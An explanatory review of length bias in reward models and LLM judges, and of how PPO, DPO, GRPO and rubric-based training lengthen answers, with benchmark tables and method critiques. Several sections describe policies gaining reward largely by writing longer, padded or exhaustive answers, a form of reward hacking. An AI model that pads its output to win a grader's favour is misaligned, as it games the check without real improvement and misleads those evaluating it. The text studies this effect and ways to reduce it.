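memorisation = average P(chosen beats rejected) with the pair in training − the same average without it

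If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, memorisation is only 0.05, because the models would have judged the pair correctly without training on it. If they are 0.85 and 0.25, memorisation is 0.60. The models get the pair right only after training on it, because what they learned from other pairs favours the wrong response.

Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by the differences between its two answers on 84 features. They trained a small network to predict the averages from these differences and from information such as who had made the choice. They estimated each feature's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its causes. One group of nine features covers length and complexity, including the number of tokens, distinct words and sentences. On PRISM, this group's average contribution was 0.36 for pairs not in the training data and 0.15 for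 pairs in it. On Community Alignment, the figures were 0.20 and 0.10.

The models did better on unseen pairs when the chosen answer was the longer and more complex one. When it was the simpler one, they depended more on having seen the pair in training. In the PRISM pairs that needed the most memorisation, the chosen answer was often very brief, sometimes a single word. A reward model can thus reduce its training loss by memorising the exceptions while keeping its general preference for length. It would then still undervalue new short answers.

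The researchers' figures don't fully support their interpretation that the larger contribution on unseen pairs shows excessive reliance on length. Once a model has memorised a pair, the pair's features matter less, so any useful feature will contribute more on unseen pairs. PRISM's participants did tend to prefer longer answers, so a good reward model should give length some weight there. The study doesn't compare the weight these models gave length with the weight people gave it in the same pairs, so it can't show whether the models gave it too much.

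Length may not be the most important feature in its group. On unseen PRISM pairs, the number of distinct words contributed 0.16 and the number of tokens 0.07. The two rise together, so it is uncertain how much each contributes, but the models may be responding partly to varied vocabulary.

The reward models were also small, with one billion parameters, although a smaller experiment with three billion gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three epochs, even though accuracy on new pairs was highest after one, so reward models trained in the usual way probably memorise less. Their models fitted most training pairs well, whereas Singhal and colleagues' models still gave similar scores to both answers in most pairs after five epochs. The two studies used different data and training settings, and it is unclear which result is more typical. In both, the models did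 worst on pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

### The shape of the relation

A correlation treats the relation between length and score as a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimated the relation's actual shape in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, as a step toward removing it. They trained reward models on 30,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. In their test data, the longer answer was preferred in 58% of pairs.

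| Base model | Longer-preferred pairs | Shorter-preferred pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% | 47.6% |

These accuracies imply that the Qwen reward model scored the longer answer higher in roughly 65% of pairs and the Gemma one in roughly 69%. Both rates are above the 58% of pairs in which the longer answer was labeled as better. Because the two models were trained on the same pairs, the choice of base model may matter too, but each was trained only once, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

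Zhao and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to find the shape of the relationship between an answer's length and its score. This network receives only the length, which it converts into 32 numbers so that it can represent curves as well as straight lines. It learns to make its output correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly.

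Suppose the score rises by 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and then stays level. An 80-token answer would score 0.8 points higher than an otherwise equal 40-token answer, which gives it a 69% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. A 240-token answer would score the same as an otherwise equal 200-token answer. The 0.02 figure is invented. The fitting method can't estimate the real value, because a correlation stays the same when all the outputs double or halve.

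The curve also combines bias with any quality that longer answers really add, because it shows how scores vary with length across many prompts. Very short answers often leave something out, and Hu and colleagues found that extra length mattered to people mainly when a summary of a Reddit post was very short. A reward model that had learned this preference accurately would produce a curve of much the same shape.

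If the flattening is general, a reward model's correlation with length will depend on which answers a researcher tests. It could be high among answers of 20 to 100 tokens and close to zero among answers of 200 to 300. This is consistent with Singhal and colleagues' results, in which the correlation was lowest on StackExchange. The language model's answers there averaged about 200 tokens before reward training, compared with 100 and 59 on the other two datasets. StackExchange differs from those datasets in other ways too, but scoring short and long answers to the same prompts with one reward model would settle the question.

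## Do current reward models favour long answers or short ones?

Recent reward models favour short answers on some tasks and long ones on others. In school mathematics, several give a correct solution a lower score when it is padded, sometimes lower than that of a wrong solution. On general requests, most still favour the longer or more elaborate answer, including at least one that penalises padding in mathematics. The strength of this preference varies a lot between models.

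### Padded solutions in mathematics

The clearest evidence of a bias toward short answers comes from the padding experiment by Fein and colleagues. They compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and with a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the solutions by attempting each problem 100 times, then wrote the padded versions.

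The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, in percent. A model without length bias would have the same figure in both columns.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
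| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model does no better than guessing when the two solutions are about equally long, so its 83.7% score reflects length and hardly any ability to judge the mathematics. The four newer models can tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but padding makes them worse at it. The AllenAI model scored the wrong solution higher on 19% of the problems when the correct one was concise and on 44% when it was padded, so padding turned a right choice into a wrong one on at least a quarter of the problems.

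The drop could have causes other than a penalty on padding. Long solutions may be harder to judge, which would pull accuracy toward 50% without any preference for short ones. Llama may also have introduced mistakes while padding, since the paper mentions checking solutions only before that step. The experiment had no padded incorrect solutions, which would have helped test these explanations. When the wrong solution is the padded one, a model that penalises padding should do better than usual, while a model that judges long text less accurately should do worse. Still, when Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each network's activations that separates padded from concise solutions, three of the four newer models regained most of the lost accuracy, and their accuracy on concise solutions barely changed. This suggests that most of the drop in those three models is probably a penalty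 on padding.

### Did training against verbosity go too far?

Developers curated the training data of newer reward models to remove the old preference for verbose answers. Fein and colleagues think this curation overcorrected, so the models now favour shorter answers.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The DeBERTa model differs from the others in age, architecture, ability and data, and nobody trained the same model with and without the curation. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline and still lose different amounts, from 7.5 to 13.9 points, so the underlying language model seems to matter too. The newer models may instead have learned a reasonable preference for concise solutions, though that would justify only a small penalty.

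If curation had produced a general preference for short answers, that preference should also appear among answers of ordinary length. To measure this, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt, then calculated the within-prompt correlation between score and length separately for GSM8K and for the general instructions of AlpacaEval. The last column gives the pooled rank correlation on RewardBench 2.

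| Reward model | Mathematics, within prompt | General instructions, within prompt | RewardBench 2, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.30 | +0.17 | +0.61 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.47 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.30 |
| AllenAI Llama-8B | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.37 |

Among ordinary mathematics solutions, the newer models are close to neutral on length, so the penalty seems to fall mainly on solutions that are unusually long or repetitive. On general instructions, all three Skywork models slightly favour longer answers, while the AllenAI model slightly favours shorter ones. These correlations are weak: even at the largest among the newer models, 0.13, length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores, compared with about half in Singhal and colleagues' 2023 model trained on human judgments.

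The correlations also include any effect that length had on the quality of the answers. A weak language model's longest answers may ramble, and a good reward model would then score them lower. The pooled figures are all positive and much larger, but they also reflect differences between prompts.

### General requests

Mathematics suits this kind of test unusually well because a solution can get longer without improving, whereas a longer answer to a brainstorming request or an open question usually covers more. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure for these open-ended requests. Other researchers have tried to address this difficulty by rewriting answers so that the better one is shorter.

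Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, did this for JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark built from the human-labelled pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference. For its length test, a language model shortened the chosen answer and lengthened the rejected one, changing the content as little as possible. A stronger model then threw out pairs in which the better answer seemed to have changed, which left 291 of 500. The measure is

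flip rate = (pairs judged correctly before the rewriting and wrongly after) / (pairs judged correctly before)

This test includes three models from the mathematics experiment. The AllenAI model, which penalised padded mathematics the most, judged 84.5% of the original pairs correctly. Of those correct judgments, 38.2% flipped, the highest rate among the seven standard reward models tested. The two larger Skywork-V2 models had lower flip rates, at 12.5% for the Qwen version and 15.5% for the Llama version.

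Some judgments would flip after any rewriting. The benchmark's other tests give an idea of how many, because they use the same method to add other features. Adding citations or an emotional tone flipped 6% to 9% of the AllenAI model's correct judgments and 3% to 7% of the Skywork models'. Length has a larger effect on all three models.

Shortening an answer can also remove something useful, in which case a flip would be correct. Two annotators checked 16 of the length pairs and found that the originally better answer was still better in all of them. Because the sample is so small, the true share of pairs in which shortening changed which answer was better could be as high as a fifth, but that is too low to explain a flip rate of 38%.

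The AllenAI model appears to reward length on general requests and penalise it in mathematics. This may be because extra text looks like repetition in a solved problem but like thoroughness in advice. The tests also differed in that the mathematics test changed only the correct answer, while JudgeBiasBench changed both answers. A flip rate also can't show a preference for short answers, because the better answer is always the one shortened.

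### Length and formatting together

*RM-Bench* covers more models and shows the situation in 2024. GPT-4o wrote correct and incorrect answers in its usual style, which is detailed and formatted with Markdown (headings, lists and bold text). It then removed the formatting to make a plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect answer in normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in hard pairs. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on length or formatting will do well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones.

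A few extra words can make a reward model score a wrong answer above a correct one. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with one word wrong. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66.

The next table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 20 best models. The last column shows the share of easy and hard pairs in which the more elaborate answer got the higher score, calculated as the average of the accuracy on easy pairs and the error rate on hard pairs. It would be 50% for a model whose scores didn't depend on style.

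| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Favours the more elaborate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 77 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 87.2 | 70.2 | 40.2 | 74 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 71 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 70 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 62 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 44 |

Nineteen of the 20 models favoured the elaborate style. The exception was SOLAR, so at least one reward model already leaned toward short, plain answers before the four newer models in Fein and colleagues' experiment were released.

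RM-Bench controls for correctness but not for content. In its chat domain, a concise correct answer averages 40 tokens, while a detailed incorrect one averages 406 without formatting and 489 with it. The hard pairs therefore compare a sentence or two with a full explanation that contains a factual error, and some readers would reasonably find the explanation more useful. In code, the most elaborate answers are only about a third longer than the concise ones. A low score in chat may partly reflect a real preference for detail, but a low score in code is much less likely to.

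Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, reran the hard pairs with five reward models, including a newer one from the Skywork-V2 series. They also collected 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the user voted for the shorter answer, and the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Hard chat | Hard code | Hard mathematics | Arena votes for the shorter answer |
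|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 22.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 34.1 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 36.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 19.1 | 24.9 | 66.8 | 50.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5 | 24.0 | 31.6 | 20.3 |

In chat, every model chose the wrong but more elaborate answer in at least two thirds of the pairs. The newer Skywork model does much better in code and mathematics, where the 2024 Skywork model got less than a third of the hard pairs right. This fits part of the overcorrection account, since newer training data seems to have weakened the effect of length and formatting in mathematics. The effect is still strong in chat, so if the curation went too far, it didn't do so in every task.

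Skywork-V2's 22.9% in the Arena column may overstate its bias towards long answers, because each of these pairs was judged by a single user, who chose the shorter answer. If 65% of users would favour the longer answer in every pair, a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would score zero on this test. Accuracy on similar pairs in which users chose the longer answer would show how much of Skywork-V2's low score is due to bias.

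None of these tests has separate results for brainstorming, summarisation, rewriting or translation. The chat results are probably the closest guide to brainstorming and open questions, where answers can run longer. They probably don't apply to translation.

### Do generative reward models differ?

As a group, current reward models do not reliably favour either long or short answers. On JudgeBiasBench's length test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped 11.2% of its correct judgments and Kimi-K2-Instruct flipped 13.0%, about the same as the best standard reward models. GPT-3.5-Turbo flipped 66.0%, and Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge answers, flipped 73.8%.

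Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps a judge resist bias, but the evidence that it helps with length bias is mixed. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had flip rates of 22.5% and 30.5%, well above that of Kimi-K2-Instruct, which the researchers don't count as a reasoning model.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges favour longer or shorter answers. Some pairs set an answer against an expanded version of itself, and others set a complete answer against a truncated one. On the expanded pairs, the Llama judge and two judges labelled Pro and Flash preferred the longer version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned toward the shorter version at −0.12. On the truncated pairs, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore mark down filler and still prefer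 a longer answer when it adds substance, as a reward model should.

The most optimistic result is in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which measured verbosity bias in 21 generative judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions. Every judge scored below 0.011, and the paper suggests that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models. It also warns against generalising from one rubric and one way of measuring length. That warning seems worth taking seriously because *Judging the Judges* found that three judges clearly preferred expanded answers, although the two papers' scores are not on a common scale.

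## What happens when a language model is trained against a reward that favours length?

The trained model's answers usually get longer, often by far more than the labels would justify, and most of the gain in reward can come from the added length. It is harder to tell whether the answers also get better, because the language models that usually judge them tend to favour longer answers too. In recent work, the way a training algorithm averages its loss may also make answers longer, whatever the reward favours.

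### Three policies trained with PPO

Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO against each of their three reward models. Each run started from a model trained only to imitate example answers. The table shows the average length, in tokens, of answers to 500 held-out prompts.

| Dataset | Before PPO | After PPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 100 | 230 | 130% |
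| StackExchange | 203 | 257 | 27% |
| Conversation | 59 | 94 | 59% |

Sampling stopped at about 256 tokens, so the StackExchange policy was writing up to the limit and would probably have gone further without it. On open-ended questions, the limit during training was only 156 tokens, so the policy can't have learned to write 230 tokens from high scores for complete answers that long. More likely, it learned to delay ending an answer and kept doing so when the limit was higher.

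PPO doesn't lengthen answers by itself. When the researchers trained a policy against their harmlessness reward, which tended to be higher for shorter answers, the policy's answers did not get longer.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length

To see whether the reward had also risen for reasons besides length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the scores before and after training within each bin. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

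In an invented example with 100 answers, 90 are about 110 tokens long and score 0 on average before training, and the other 10 are about 210 tokens long and score 1. After training, 10 short answers score 0.1 and 90 long ones score 1.1. The average score rises from 0.1 to 1.0, a gain of 0.9. Within each length bin the gain is only 0.1, so 11% of the total is non-length gain. The rest comes from the model writing more long answers.

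| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| StackExchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% estimate is uncertain because answers to open-ended questions from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few bins allowed a comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, whose answers stayed closer to the original lengths. The 15% from that run is probably the better estimate, though length still accounts for most of the gain. The share on StackExchange is high partly because answers there began close to the length limit and had little room to gain reward by growing.

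The measure also counts useful elaboration as a length effect. If a policy learns to add a missing explanation and the answer moves up three length bins, the higher score in the new bin counts toward length. A low non-length share therefore shows that the policy learned few ways to raise its score at a given length, not that the added text was worthless.

### A reward made of length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

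reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward peaks at 1 when an answer reaches the target length L, which the paper sets at 156, 250 and 120 tokens for the three datasets. The paper also tests best-of-8 selection by length, which keeps the longest of eight answers from the starting model. Each cell in the table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against the starting model.

| Policy | Open-ended questions | StackExchange | Conversation |
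|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. Using thousands of preference labels gave no measurable advantage over using a formula that counts tokens.

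The other two rows don't fit the explanation that the judges simply prefer longer answers. On open-ended questions, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length evidently changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetition and filler are improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages them, and the policy has to reach the target length by writing something more descriptive. On two datasets, training without the penalty produced longer answers that won less often, which supports this explanation.

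On open-ended questions, the policy trained on the learned reward also wrote nearly twice as much as the length-only policy, but the difference in their win rates was well within the margin of error.

### Changing PPO and keeping the reward model

Could a developer keep the same reward model and stop the growth during training? Singhal and colleagues tried four changes:

- They subtracted a running average from the rewards and divided by their running standard deviation.
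- They tripled the KL penalty, from β = 0.04 to 0.12.
- They added (1 − length / N) · s to the reward, where N is roughly the starting model's average length and s is the running standard deviation of the reward.
- They replaced any answer more than 24 tokens above the starting average with another from the same batch, so that no update encouraged it.

The cells again give length in tokens and a win rate, now against standard PPO. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

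| Version | Open-ended questions | StackExchange | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Scaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

Scaling the rewards shortened answers to open-ended questions by 44% with no measurable drawback. No method worked as well on the other datasets. Every policy that trained successfully still wrote longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than standard PPO. The stronger KL penalty left conversational answers slightly longer than standard PPO did, which makes sense because it penalises improbable text, and a long answer need not be improbable.

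In four of the six runs that directly penalised or excluded long answers, the policy found no other usable way to raise the score. These failed runs may be the most informative, because blocking length should have pushed the policy toward other ways if the reward model had many. Changing the reward model had more effect. When PPO used a reward model trained on length-balanced StackExchange pairs, its answers shortened to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time.

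### Judges that favour longer answers too

All of these win rates come from AlpacaFarm, which prompts OpenAI's language models to imitate human annotators. If these simulated annotators share the reward model's bias towards length, an answer can win because it is longer, and a policy that keeps its answers short will look worse than it is.

AlpacaEval, a related benchmark, shows how sensitive such a judge can be to length. It uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* tested the baseline model against itself and found that it won 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

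The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

The model term measures the general difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. Each model has its own coefficient φ, which the regression estimates by comparing verdicts on instructions where the model's answer was relatively long with verdicts on those where it was relatively short.

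As in the regression for Reddit summaries, setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when its instructions changed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings, as one would expect if their training had exploited a preference for length that the judge shared.

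Like the summary regression, the correction subtracts any real value that the extra length added. It can also be manipulated. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only the strong ones intact, the regression attributed the poor results to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They now penalise large values of φ, which lowers the figure to 12.2%.

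The penalty on φ probably weakens the correction for the policies discussed here. If a policy's answers are about three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh in the length term stays between 0.96 and 1 for most instructions. The length term is therefore nearly constant, and the regression can barely separate it from the model term. The penalty then shifts the length effect into the model term, where it is counted as quality.

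### Does the judge reward length or information?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide what an LLM judge rewards into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. They assume perceived quality rises with the sum of the two.

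To test the first part, they had GPT-4 answer in ways that changed the desirability but kept the entropy similar. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version had a win rate below 50% against the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. To test the second part, they asked for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt asking for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

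So this judge doesn't reward length itself, which agrees with the poor results for the longest of eight answers. But entropy doesn't measure usefulness. An invented statistic is hard to predict and adds information mass, and so does a correct aside that the reader didn't need. The experiments support the claim that both parts matter, but they don't show whether people value the extra information as much as GPT-4 does. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while a person preferred the short answer.

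### Best-of-n selection

Selection can also lengthen answers, but only as far as the starting model's own samples allow. Singhal and colleagues' figures permit a rough estimate. If scores and lengths among the answers to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution, the answer with the highest score exceeds the average length by

(within-prompt correlation) × (length of the longest answer − average length)

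On open-ended questions, the longest of eight answers was 41 tokens above average and the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, so the answer with the highest score should be about 30 tokens longer than average. PPO added 130 tokens. The same calculation gives 25 extra tokens on StackExchange, where PPO added 54, and 39 in conversation, where PPO added 35. The choice between PPO and picking the highest-scoring of eight answers affects length least when the starting model's answers already vary widely in length.

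Little of this necessarily improves the answers, since choosing the longest of eight answers helped only on StackExchange. Choosing answers by a better score than length can help more. AlpacaEval's leaderboard lists Samba-CoE-v0.2 with and without best-of-16 selection. Selection lengthened its answers by 7% and raised its win rate from 21.8% to 27.0%. About three quarters of that 5.2-point gain (3.9 points) remained after controlling for length.

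### DPO

Training with DPO also makes outputs longer. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, outputs after DPO averaged 164 tokens on open-ended questions, 248 on StackExchange and 68 in conversation. Each average was higher than before DPO but lower than with PPO.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found larger growth in answer length with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in their conversation data, compared with 38 and 35 in their summarisation data. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as either kind, and they were longer when the penalty for departing from the starting model was weaker.

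How can a difference of three or four tokens in the labels lead to that? A DPO policy has an implicit reward, which is the score that would make it the best possible policy:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on answers the policy wrote itself. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so some of the association may reflect differences between prompts. Still, they suggest that checking the preference data can miss a length bias that appears only once the policy has moved away from those data.

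The growth came early. In the conversation run, answers had nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate according to GPT-4 peaked at that point, and further training added length without adding wins. Park and colleagues then changed the loss to

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected))

When the chosen answer is longer, the added term lowers the loss on that pair, so the pair changes the policy less. With α = 0.01, the gradient at the start of training is proportional to 0.38 instead of 0.50 if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, and to 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. In conversation tasks, the policy trained this way kept improving over two epochs and ended ahead of ordinary DPO, with answers little more than half as long.

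*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's loss is itself sensitive to length, so labels may not be the only cause of longer answers. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer contributes more terms to the comparison. Correcting for this shortened answers by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

### Open-ended reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

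Many developers have since moved from PPO to GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used GRPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena, with two Qwen3 models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. They also tested a version that multiplies the reward by

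1 / (1 + 0.33 · length / group average length)

An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The table gives benchmark scores, with average length in tokens in parentheses.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |
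| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary GRPO at least doubled the length of answers in every row. Models trained with the rescaled reward scored as well or better with answers near the original length, so the added text wasn't needed to reach these scores. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score even fell as its answers grew.

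The reward model in this experiment was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of only 0.13 on general instructions, and it penalised padding in mathematics. A weak correlation among a small model's ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that answers will grow only modestly in training. A small preference for length can accumulate over many updates, and the policy may begin to produce kinds of answers for which the preference is stronger, as Park and colleagues found with DPO.

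Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used the same reward model in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* and saw much less growth in length. After training on 13,000 prompts for writing, instruction following and decision support, Qwen3-4B's total output grew by 11% and GLM-4.7-Flash's by 10%. These totals include the models' reasoning, so the final answers may have grown by more or less.

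Weng and colleagues' method computes advantages from the reward alone, then adds a bonus for brevity only to answers with a positive advantage. This cut output length by about 32%, to below that of the untrained models, and preserved 102% and 98% of the average improvement in quality. They also tested the method of Li and colleagues, which preserved only 70% to 76% of the improvement at similar lengths. This result is less favourable than the one in Li and colleagues' own paper, but it comes from the developers of a competing method.

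Training GLM against the reward without any length control raised its score for creative writing from 48 to 81, but lowered its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 53 to 40. Leading reward models also scored lowest on precise instructions in RewardBench 2. A policy can apparently get worse at skills the reward model measures poorly, even while it improves at others.

Some developers now expect answers to grow longer during training and try to limit this. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) adds a training penalty that increases with the length of the final answer, because model-generated rewards on open-ended tasks are prone to hacking.

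### Rubrics and the growth to 4,900 tokens

A newer kind of reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, published in September, trained Qwen3 models this way on medical, legal and financial questions. The reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

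Some criteria have negative weights and describe faults. They used GRPO with no effective KL penalty and a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer.

During training, the average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens on the legal tasks and 2,400 on the financial tasks to about 4,900 on both. By the end, 35% to 96% of answers hit the length limit, depending on the run. Answers grew with every grading model used for training on these tasks, so a quirk of one grader can't explain the growth.

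A rubric gives a model an incentive to write more. An answer that covers twelve points has more chances to meet a criterion than one that covers five, and a superfluous point lowers the score only if it meets a negative criterion. For a legal question, though, covering more relevant points may be what an expert would want. Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for reward hacking and state that they can't use their observations to distinguish useful elaboration from an incentive to be verbose or from exploitation of the reward.

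The independent graders used for evaluation don't resolve this, because they applied the same kind of rubric. They can catch a training grader's mistaken verdicts, but they will also give credit for exhaustive coverage. The growth in length seems to have done some harm. In the financial run with GPT oss 120B as the grader, 96% of answers hit the length limit, and the policy scored 0.38, compared with 0.45 or 0.46 for policies trained with four other graders. Answers cut off at the limit may have lost points they would otherwise have earned.

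Rubric rewards can also shorten answers. When the smallest Qwen3 model was trained on medical questions with a very inaccurate grader, its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one token.

### Growth that comes from the loss

GRPO can lengthen answers even when the reward doesn't favour length. In its original form, the algorithm divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. For example, if two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token is weighted by −0.005 in a 200-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Among correct answers, the shorter ones are encouraged more strongly per token.

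The answers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that part of this growth may come from the division by length. They propose removing both that division and the division by the group's standard deviation, and report that their version prevents wrong answers from getting progressively longer. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

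Other experiments show the same asymmetry. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer output than training on correct ones alone. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers were also longer than correct ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO's averaging. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight.

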